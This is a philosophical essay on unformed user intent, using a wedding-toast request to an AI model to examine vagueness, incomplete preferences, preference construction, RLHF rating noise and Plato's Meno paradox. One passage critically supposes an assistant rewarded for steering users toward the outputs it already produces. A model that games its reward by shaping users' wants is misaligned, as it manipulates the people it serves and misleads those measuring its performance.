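Fine compares a vague sentence to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion", and an ambiguous one to several pictures laid on top of each other. The question "Who is the president of this country?" is ambiguous because whoever asks it normally means one particular country, and a clarification establishes which one. The request for a toast looks the same in writing, but it is like the unfinished picture because the user hasn't finished working out what they want.

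There are two limits to the comparison. Fine requires that a statement which is already true or false stays that way as the language becomes more precise. *DiscoverLLM* builds a similar condition into its model of a user, whose requirements at each turn include all the earlier ones:

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

On this model, the 40 toasts that fail on every completion can be discarded immediately. But real people also take requirements back. If she gives up the word limit, the eight long toasts are candidates again, and she has changed her standard rather than completed it. The list of open completions also has blurred edges. She may be unsure, for example, whether she would even consider a toast in verse. This makes the range from 54% to 100% more precise than anything one would find in practice. Fine discusses the parallel problem of borderline cases of borderline cases. He later proposed a different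 approach to vagueness, but the calculations here only require checking each completion in turn.

### Choosing without a best toast

If the wedding is tonight, she needs a toast whether or not she has a standard. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, showed that a choice made without a settled standard can still be reasonable. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. The two are the same when a person can rank every pair of options, but when the ranking has gaps, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

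Sen's example is a man called Ashraf, who can prevent one of two atrocities but not both. Terrorists have threatened to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Even after thinking it through, Ashraf might judge neither outcome at least as good as the other. He would then have no optimal choice. But he can rule out anything worse than both, such as the destruction of all of Iraq, and either of the remaining options is maximal.

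To apply this to the toasts, we can call one toast better than another if at least one completion ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. This rule is an addition to Sen's account, which doesn't derive rankings from completions. If her possible standards only passed or failed toasts, the six that are warm and gently funny would be optimal, because they do at least as well as any other toast on every completion. They are a safe choice, and a friend helping her at the last minute might sensibly recommend them.

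But standards usually rank options as well as passing or failing them. The six toasts are compromises, so the best plain toast will probably beat them all if she concludes that she wants plain affection, and the funniest toast will beat them if she decides to tease. The best plain toast, the funniest toast and the best compromise are then all maximal but none is optimal, so she can reasonably read out any of the three. She would have no reason to choose a toast that fails on every completion.

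Sen separates two kinds of incompleteness. Ashraf's is assertive, which means he has finished reasoning and concluded that neither toast is better, leaving a gap in his ranking. Incompleteness is tentative when someone is still gathering information or weighing considerations. Unformed intent is usually closer to the tentative kind. The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because showing forty more drafts to someone with an assertive gap is unlikely to change their view.

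The user's choice doesn't supply the missing standard either. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen pointed out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. If a user reads out the funniest toast because the taxi is waiting, her choice doesn't show that the plain ones were failures.

### How each remedy misfires

Suppose she, or an assistant on her behalf, adds the words "plain and affectionate" to the request. The model complies, but eight toasts in every hundred are still too long, so 92 now pass the first standard. If gentle jokes appear in these as often as before, in six of 46, then 12 of the 92 also pass the second standard. The failure rate has fallen from 54% to 8% on the first standard, risen from 80% to 88% on the second and stayed at 100% on the third. The edit looks like a great success to anyone who measures it against the standard it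 introduced, and it would be one if she had already decided on plain affection. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, adding detail is always progress because each detail restores something the experimenters had deleted, but nobody deleted anything from her request.

Controlling the sampling doesn't help either. At temperature zero she might get the same plain toast every time, which would fail 0% of the time on the first completion and 100% on the other two. If she runs the prompt three times instead, her chance of getting at least one acceptable toast is 0.84, 0.49 or zero, depending on the completion, and she can't yet tell which toast is acceptable.

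Checking and correcting works for length. The word counter removes the eight long toasts, which is worth doing if she is firm about the limit. But nobody can measure the accuracy of a tone check without first dividing the toasts into good and bad. Suppose a reviewer flags every toast outside the first group of 46. On the first completion, the reviewer makes no mistakes. On the second, the reviewer flags 40 of the 80 bad toasts (50%) and 14 of the 20 good ones (70%), which is worse than guessing. On the third, the share of good toasts flagged is undefined because there are no good toasts.

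One could instead show her each toast and ask for a yes or a no. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what is lost when people are forced to choose like this. Developers often use one language model to rate another's outputs, and they choose the rating model by how well it agrees with people. Those people usually have to pick a single answer even when they consider more than one reasonable. In a test with five commercial models that rated text for toxicity, the model chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

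If she has to answer yes or no for each toast, she says no to the 40 that fail on every completion. If she says yes to half of the other 60, the recorded failure rate is 70%. If she feels generous and says yes to all 60, it is 40%. Both rates would look plausible in a report. Letting her answer "either" would be more honest, but her case would still differ from those Guerdan and colleagues studied. Their theory assumes that each rater has a stable set of answers they would consistently endorse when rating carefully. Those raters can disagree with one another or find an item ambiguous, but she may say "either" today and "no" on Thursday because she has worked something out in between.

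### Is this only indifference?

A sceptic might say that a person who can't choose between two toasts evidently doesn't mind which she gets. Every toast she can't rule out would then count as acceptable, and the arithmetic would work again.

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has not ranked them. *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Sen's theory, compares saving a human life with winning a sum of money and with winning a slightly larger sum. Someone may rank neither prize against the life but still prefer the larger prize to the smaller. If they were indifferent between the life and the smaller prize, they would prefer the larger prize to the life. They don't, so they aren't indifferent.

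The woman can take the same test with two toasts. Suppose she can't choose between a plain toast and a teasing one, and someone corrects the spelling of the groom's name in the teasing one. She prefers the corrected version to the original. If she had been indifferent between the two toasts, she should now prefer the corrected one to the plain one, so if she is still torn, the objection fails. She might not notice a small improvement, so the test works best with one she clearly cares about.

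The arithmetic still works when a user is indifferent, which is another reason to treat indifference separately. Fine invented a word that applies to numbers above 15 and doesn't apply to numbers below 13, and he left 13, 14 and 15 undecided. He contrasted it with a word that applies to all numbers above 15 and to no others. The second word is very general, but it is defined for every number. The student who would be happy with any competent essay has a standard like the second word. Almost every output meets it, so the failure rate is low and well defined. The woman's standard is like the first word, and it doesn't determine whether most of the toasts in front of her pass or fail.

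### Does a hidden disposition already fix the answer?

Perhaps she has a standard without knowing it. For each toast, there may be a fact about how she would react if she read it, and the set of toasts she would accept could then serve as A. Some philosophers similarly hold that vague words like "bald" have exact boundaries that people are unable to find.

The phrase "if she read it" causes a problem because what she would accept can depend on what she reads first. Suppose a teasing toast would remind her how she and her sister used to talk, so that she would accept the 20 teasing toasts if she read one of them first, but would settle on the 46 if she started with a plain one. Both facts about her are real, and an observer who knew her well might predict them. But they yield two different sets, and nothing makes either reading order the true test of what she wanted beforehand. Her dispositions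 determine how her standard would develop under various conditions, but they don't determine what it is before she reads.

One could reply by specifying ideal conditions, for instance that she has read everything, slept on it and talked to her mother. If every reasonable route under those conditions led to the same set of toasts, the objection would succeed. She would have had a standard without noticing it, which would make her more like the editor. How often the routes converge is an empirical question that the argument leaves open. The argument applies only where they diverge, and only to the extent that they do. If all routes agreed about 90 of the 100 toasts, the failure rate would be uncertain by at most ten percentage points.

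*DiscoverLLM* shows how easily discovering a preference can be confused with forming one. It describes refinements that the user "has not yet formed but could adopt", but also says the user recognizes them as a match for "latent preferences". A latent preference already exists, so it can't also be unformed. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant discovered a wish or helped to create it has to choose between the two descriptions.

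### Can her final verdict serve as the standard?

By the end of the evening she may know exactly what she wants. If she settles on a teasing toast, we can recheck the 100 and find that 80 fail. It then seems that the failure rate was 80% all along and she only needed time to see it.

The calculation is correct, and it may be useful as a description of how well the earlier toasts fit the later standard. But it is a questionable diagnosis of what went wrong in the earlier runs. If she had read a plain toast first and settled on plain affection, the rate would have been 54%, with the same prompt, model and 100 toasts. Only what happened afterwards differs, so the additional 26 failures can't be due to the prompt or the model. The diagnosis is also circular, because the toasts are judged by a standard that reading them helped her form.

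Abbaschian allows a later correction or clarification to count as evidence of what a speaker originally meant, which is sound when the speaker already had a standard. The accountant did, so when he sees a solemn draft and objects that the story is supposed to be funny, his complaint is evidence of what he had in mind when he typed the request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* likewise scores only the final turn of a conversation, which works because its simulation fixes the user's hidden state in advance. But the woman might say "no, it should be funny" in the same words and be deciding only at that moment.

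A final verdict may also not amount to a standard. If she picks a maximal toast because time has run out and reads it aloud, she has still decided nothing about the other 99.

### Can probabilities restore the arithmetic?

The most technical reply gives each completion a probability. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that she will want plain affection, 30% that she will want to tease and 20% that she will want to talk about their father. The expected failure rate is

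0.5 × 54% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 71%

It even splits as before, into 8% from toasts that are too long and an average of 63% from toasts that comply but disappoint.

Abbaschian's list of the ways misunderstandings arise begins with the speaker who has "not formed a sufficiently determinate meaning" before speaking. His model represents the speaker's intention as a probability distribution over meanings, spread out when the intention is unsettled and concentrated when it is settled. The intended meaning M is a draw from that distribution, and misunderstanding is defined by comparing M with what the listener understood. But if the speaker hasn't settled on a meaning, no draw has taken place, so there is no M to compare. Abbaschian also distinguishes the risk of a misunderstanding, which is a probability over possible episodes, from whether one occurred in a given episode. When the intent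 is unformed, the model can still give the risk, but nothing determines whether a misunderstanding occurred.

The same probability can describe two different situations. An observer who doesn't know what the accountant wants might give 50% to "funny". The accountant already has a preference, so the 50% describes the observer's ignorance of it, and a single question can remove that ignorance without changing the accountant. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* uses a standard model of this situation, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts on limited evidence about a state that always has a value but can't be seen directly. When the same observer gives 50% to "plain" for the woman, there is no fact yet for a question to uncover. The first situation is like not having heard who won last year's election, and the second is like betting on next year's. The bet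 can be a good one, but it can't misidentify the winner, because there isn't one yet.

The 71% makes sense as a forecast. It makes even more sense for a company whose customers each have a settled standard. If half want plain toasts, 30% want teasing ones and the rest want something only they could have supplied, then 71% is the company's failure rate, and the objection is correct.

When one woman's intent is unformed, the assistant can change the odds in the forecast by what it shows her. Election forecasters mostly can't do this. If the assistant shows her plain toasts first and this raises the probability of the first completion to 80%, with 10% for each of the others, the expected failure rate drops from 71% to about 61%, even though none of the toasts has improved. A developer who rewarded an assistant for lowering this rate would be rewarding it partly for writing better toasts and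 partly for leading people to want the toasts it already writes.

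## Are wants found or made?

Psychologists and economists have argued since the early 1970s about whether real people are often in the position of the woman with the unwritten toast. The debate has mostly been about bets, consumer goods and opinion polls. They call a want a "preference", which usually means ranking one option above another.

One view is that preferences exist before anyone asks about them and that people discover them through experience. The economist Charles Plott named this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In Sugden's summary of the hypothesis (*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, 2024), people may behave erratically when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentive and practice their choices come to reflect stable underlying preferences. *DiscoverLLM* uses the same idea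 when it gives its simulated users "latent preferences".

The other side holds that people often build a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the difference. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view.

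If Plott's view fits the woman, she already has a standard, and an assistant should help her find it. If Slovic's view fits, she could form any of several standards, and the assistant's questions and drafts will affect which one she forms.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The dispute started with *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize (the P bet), and the other a small chance of a large one (the $ bet). Many students who chose the P bet then priced the $ bet higher.

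Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where the chips were worth 25 cents each, and reported it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. One pair of bets was:

- P bet: 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, 1 in 12 to lose 24
- $ bet: 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, 10 in 12 to lose 5

The two have the same average return:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

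$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they set a higher minimum selling price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. This is costly for anyone who keeps it up. Suppose a man values the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14, but would rather have the P bet. He pays 14 chips for the $ bet, swaps it for the P bet and sells that for 8. He loses 6 chips each time he does this, without playing either bet.

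Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

Economists had good reason to dislike this result, because their theories assume that a person's ranking doesn't depend on how they are asked for it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979), the same Plott who later proposed that people discover their preferences, set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen ways in which the finding might be irrelevant to economics, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. They paid real money, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions,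 but the reversals persisted. When people chose the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time with nothing at stake, and 70% of the time with real money.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced the source of the inconsistency by also offering people a fixed sum of money in place of each bet. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Slovic adds that "overpricing" only describes the direction of the gap and doesn't imply that the choice was the person's true preference and the price a mistake.

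The effect also appears outside gambling. In one problem that Slovic describes, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues think that choosing pushes people towards whichever feature they consider most important, partly because such a choice is easy to justify.

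Two companies may therefore get different rankings from the same people if one asks them to pick the better of two drafts and the other asks them to score each draft out of ten. The woman might pick the plain toast because affection matters most at a wedding, but give the teasing one a higher score because it has better lines. Neither answer is obviously her real view. But the casino bets had equal average returns, so choosing either one wasn't clearly a mistake. The experiment doesn't show that changing the form of the question would make someone rank a toast that humiliates her sister above one she loves.

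### Does practice uncover a preference or train one?

If Plott is right, reversals should fade as people gain experience, and in some experiments they have. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result as a reduction. But when Sugden and his collaborators tested the discovered preference hypothesis around 2000, violations of the standard economic theory of choice often persisted after people had repeated a task for money, sometimes in a market.

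Even if markets eliminated every disagreement between people's prices and their choices, that wouldn't settle whether wants are found or made. People who lose money whenever the two disagree have a reason to make them agree, whether or not they had an underlying preference. It would be better evidence for discovery if people reached the same answers from different starting points.

People who seem to be learning what they want may just be learning the rules. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) examines the view that anomalies are errors in stating preferences and don't contradict the standard theory. A later paper, *Preference Discovery*, takes from it a distinction between learning one's objective circumstances and learning one's own tastes. A user who finds that asking for "punchy" prose produces many exclamation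 marks has learned something about the model. If she reads five teasing toasts and notices that they make her wince, she has learned something about herself, but this doesn't show whether she already disliked such toasts or came to dislike them as she read.

Sugden recounts a more basic objection from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Plott explained stable choices by rationality and brought in psychology only for the anomalies. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that treats accurate sight as needing no explanation and studies only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly on a clear day. Similarly, a user's steady and erratic preferences could come from the same process, so steadiness alone doesn't show that she found a preference rather than made it.

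Plott's conditions of practice and incentive may hold for a press officer who has put out a hundred announcements and seen which ones got coverage, but they don't hold for the woman, who will give one toast and get feedback only afterward.

### An arbitrary start can still look orderly

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that consistency is a sign of a real preference. Fifty-five business students looked at six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each wrote down the last two digits of their US social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that a real purchase might follow.

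Students whose digits fell in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Almost everyone still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Each student's prices were sensible relative to one another, but their overall level depended partly on a number unrelated to the goods.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Ioannidis,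 Offerman and Sloof (2020) made it obvious to people that the starting price for a bottle of wine was random, and found no effect in a large sample. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined the published studies and still found a moderate average effect. The starting number evidently affects the prices people name in some settings, but it is unlikely to triple them.

When a user's requests for changes to a draft are consistent, that doesn't prove they wanted the final result before they saw the draft. Suppose the first toast the woman sees is long and full of jokes. She asks for something a little shorter, then a little gentler, then a little shorter again. Because her requests are consistent, she seems to have had a particular kind of toast in mind from the start. But if the first toast had been brief and solemn, she might have made equally consistent requests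 and settled on a different one.

Unlike a social security number, a first draft contains ideas, which may give the user a good reason to shift her preferences towards it. If a draft reminds her of a holiday she had forgotten, its influence on her isn't arbitrary.

### The reasons people give

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people can explain their own choices, as we might hope users can. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

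Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations did not clearly differ in confidence or detail from explanations of genuine choices.

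The same laboratory later got a similar result in a supermarket. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite, and then took a second sample while explaining their choice. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenters could swap in the jam or tea the shopper had turned down. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the pair was as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

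So a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice. This matters when an assistant asks a user why she kept a paragraph and then treats her answer as a requirement for the next draft. She may be describing the paragraph in front of her, and could have praised a different one in its place just as readily.

Choice blindness doesn't show that people had no preference. A man may have liked the first face slightly more and failed to check the photograph in his hand. The trials were also quick, and nothing depended on them. The woman will have to read her toast aloud to people who know her, and she would very likely notice if an assistant replaced her affectionate toast with a cruel one.

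Giving reasons can also change what people say they like. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people name the features easiest to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then adjust their ratings to match.

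This counts as a worsening only if the experts were right about the jam, and there are no experts on which toast suits one particular sister. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoids this problem by using people's own later opinion. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster, which is easier to justify, over a reproduction of a painting, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Similarly, if an assistant made the editor from the earlier example explain each rejection, she might start rejecting drafts for the faults she can name.

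These were small studies, and they don't support the popular advice to stop thinking and go with one's gut. A related claim is that people make better complex decisions after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested this on 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. The evidence against asking for reasons too early is stronger than the evidence against reflection.

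### Answers from people with no opinion

Everyone in these experiments could at least taste the jam or see the face. In surveys, people may answer a question without having any view on it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964).

His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On questions such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers moved around a great deal. They might have been changing their minds, but Converse noticed that the pattern over time didn't fit. Suppose a share *p* of people have a fixed opinion, the others toss a coin each time, and the two possible answers are about equally common. The correlation between any two interviews is then

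r = p

however far apart they are. If 40% have opinions, it is 0.4 after two years and still 0.4 after four. If everyone were drifting gradually instead, a correlation of 0.4 after two years would fall to about 0.4², or 0.16, after four. On the power and housing question the two correlations were about the same, as the coin-tossing model predicts.

The political scientist Christopher Achen disputed this in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). Vague questions also produce unstable answers, and when he corrected for their unreliability, the underlying attitudes looked fairly stable. John Zaller offered a third account, in which people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their mind. All three accounts can explain why someone says yes in one interview and no in the next. They differ on whether the person has no view,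 has a definite view that the question fails to capture, or has many considerations that don't form a single view. The woman is closest to the people Zaller describes.

The same problem affects the ratings that developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will favour. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether those judgments are preferences. They separate four kinds of response. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. A constructed preference carries some, but depends on which considerations happened to be prominent. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the rating process,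 such as a confusing scale or a rater who misread the text. A genuine preference should stay stable over time and when the question is reworded.

They looked for conflicts in two existing collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, both on 100-point scales. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given conflicting scores to exactly the same exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

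The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the conflicts, not 57% of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the conflicts largely by content, calling a conflict a non-attitude when the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude therefore nearly follows from the definition, and it is little evidence of what the raters were thinking. Someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 another may be indifferent to greetings and unsure what the numbers mean.

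Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that the conflicts affect results is more worrying. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistency were pure noise around a shared opinion, removing it shouldn't move the average in one direction. Some of the link between consistency and high scores could come from the scale itself, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering the raters would produce a better model.

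The advice to exclude or discount non-attitudes makes sense for a training set, where other raters can supply the missing judgments, but it would be a mistake to discount the woman's wavering. Unlike the "Hello" rater, who probably doesn't care about the greeting, she cares about the toast, and her changes of mind may be the only sign that she is working out what she wants. Consistency checks can also miss when raters interpret a question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still be perfectly consistent.

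### Broad leanings, local detail

Few people in this debate believe that wants are entirely found or entirely made. Slovic limits his claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, who had done much of the work on construction himself, argued in 2008 that his field had overstated the role of construction because many of its demonstrations used unusual tasks designed to produce the effect. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them and can lie dormant until the person encounters the right object.

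In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) take a middle position that suits writing rather well. Before seeing Nintendo's Wii console, a person could already have wanted games to feel lifelike, but could not have preferred its motion-sensitive remote. On this account, the broad disposition is fairly stable, and people translate it into preferences for particular features when they choose, depending on the options available.

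Kivetz and colleagues cite a simple formula from Tversky and Simonson for combining the two:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

V is how attractive option x is to a person who sees it among the set of options S. The term v is the value x has for the person regardless of the other options, g is what those options add or subtract, and θ is how much weight g gets. If θ is zero, the person's answers depend only on the fixed values given by v.

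Suppose the plain toast has a value of 6 for her, the teasing one 5 and a cruel one −10, and θ is 1. Shown only those three, she picks the plain one. The assistant then adds a clumsier version of the teasing toast. People tend to like an option more when they see it beside a similar but worse one, so suppose this adds 2 to the teasing toast, which now wins by 7 to 6. The same boost would raise the cruel toast only to −8. Context can therefore change her choice between the plain and teasing toasts, which she values almost equally, but her dislike of cruelty still rules out the cruel one. Kivetz and colleagues also point out that this effect requires some existing preference, because she has to recognize the clumsy version as worse before it can make the better one more appealing.

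They concede that it is currently hard to test whether a given choice came from a disposition or from its context. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that his notion of "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable. A man who always starts by asking what his grandmother would have thought will construct much the same preference each time, and it will look as if he had stored it. But Simon and colleagues (2008) argue that constructed preferences can serve the decision at hand without binding later ones, so the tone the woman settles on for this toast may tell an assistant little about the next speech she gives.

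If the middle position is right, an assistant can reasonably rely on the woman's broad leanings, such as wanting her sister to feel loved, but should be much less sure of any inference about how many jokes that requires.

Late in his life, in emails that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested a way to tell which details are open. He proposed showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one speaks for them. His example was a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who first said they wouldn't replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the lost cash first stayed with buying. They seemed to regard one answer as more truly theirs. But when he showed people that they had chosen differently depending on whether a question described lives saved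 or lives lost, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt like the real one.

Kahneman called these observations informal, and Sugden doubted that people's sense of which answer is truly theirs is as stable as the method needs. The method is still easy to try with a user who has praised a plain draft in one conversation and a teasing one in another. If she looks at both and immediately says she liked the plain one only because of her mood, she probably has a leaning toward the teasing style that is worth following. If she can't say, asking her again which one she really meant is unlikely to help.

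## How one can look for something one cannot describe

The woman who can't say which of two drafts is truly hers may still keep looking and insist that she hasn't found the right toast yet. But if she can't describe that toast and has no settled standard for it, it isn't clear what she is comparing the drafts with.

The oldest version of the puzzle is in Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924). Meno has tried to define virtue and failed. Socrates says that he doesn't know what virtue is either, and proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for a thing when he knows nothing of its nature, and which of the things he doesn't know he will take as his target. He also asks how Socrates would know, if he happened upon it, that this was the thing he didn't know. Socrates restates the challenge as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

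1. You either know a thing or you don't.
2. If you know it, you can't search for it, because you have no need to.
3. If you don't know it, you can't search for it, because you don't know what to look for.
4. So nobody can search for anything.

This restatement covers the difficulty of knowing what to look for but leaves out Meno's last question, about how to recognize the answer. Recognizing the answer is the harder problem for the woman.

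### Knowing part of what one is looking for

The argument works only if "know" changes its meaning between the second premise and the third. If knowing a thing means knowing everything about it, the second premise is true but the third is false, because someone who doesn't know everything may still know enough to start looking. If it means knowing anything about it, the third is true but the second is false, because someone who knows a little can still want to know the rest. According to a note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno*, an earlier passage uses a very strong Greek phrase for "absolutely nothing at all", which hints at the question of whether knowing is all or nothing.

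Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to recollect it. He demonstrates this on a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Shown a square with two-foot sides, the boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area, or eight square feet. He suggests four feet, which gives an area of 16, and then three feet, which gives 9. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the square built on it has an area of exactly 8. The boy couldn't have described that line in advance, since its length is √8, or about 2.83 feet. But whether or not his soul learned geometry before birth, he could search for the line because he knew what area he needed and could check each guess by counting.

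Polanyi thought the paradox showed that scientists must rely on knowledge they can't state. Simpson (2026), in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, quotes his claim that if all knowledge could be clearly stated, "we cannot know a problem or look for its solution." Scientists plainly do both. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replies that one can escape the paradox without appealing to tacit knowing. The slave boy example supports Bradie, because anyone can write down the test "area equals 8". The editor is a better example for Polanyi, because she can't write down her test.

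Neither way out is enough for the woman, because both rely on something that existed before the search. The square on the diagonal had an area of 8 before the boy thought of it, and the editor had her standard before she read the essay. Recognizing something means noticing that it meets a standard, which is impossible if there is no standard yet. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) about a man who writes a sign in his diary whenever he has a particular private sensation. If the man cannot check that today's sensation is the same as last week's, then whatever seems right to him will be right, and the word "right" means nothing. If the woman says "that's the one" about a toast, but would have been equally correct to say it about another, she has made a decision, even if she feels she has found something.

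Polanyi wrote elsewhere that to see a problem is to surmise that a hidden possibility exists, and that this surmise can be true or false. The woman's feeling that the right toast exists is such a surmise, so it could be false. Even so, she doesn't know "absolutely nothing". The toast is for her sister, it mustn't humiliate her, and the woman must be able to say it with a straight face. These requirements are enough for her to begin and to reject many drafts, but they don't explain how she could get from them to a full standard, or whether she could go wrong in doing so.

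### Expressing a feeling to find out what it is

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that artists regularly look for something they cannot yet describe. *The Principles of Art* (Collingwood, 1938) begins with craft, in which the maker knows precisely what he will produce before he produces it. A joiner knows a table's measurements before he cuts the wood. If he knows only that it will be somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six, he isn't working as a craftsman.

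Collingwood then imagines a poet who makes up verses on a walk and alters them until he likes them, and a sculptor who plays with clay and finds it turning into a little dancing man. Neither is following a plan, so if their works are art, however slight, then not all art consists in carrying out a plan. He still thinks that the greatest works may always contain some planning, and that a building or a jar may be both craft and art.

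The poet starts with an emotion he can't yet identify instead of a plan. At first he knows only that he is agitated, and can say no more than "I feel … I don't know what I feel." Finding words for the emotion makes him conscious of what it is, and his sense of oppression lifts, though the emotion may remain. A man who puts his anger into bitter words is still angry afterwards, but he now knows that he is. Because the poet learns what the emotion is only by expressing it, he can't work out in advance which words would express it, so Collingwood concludes that expression can have no technique.

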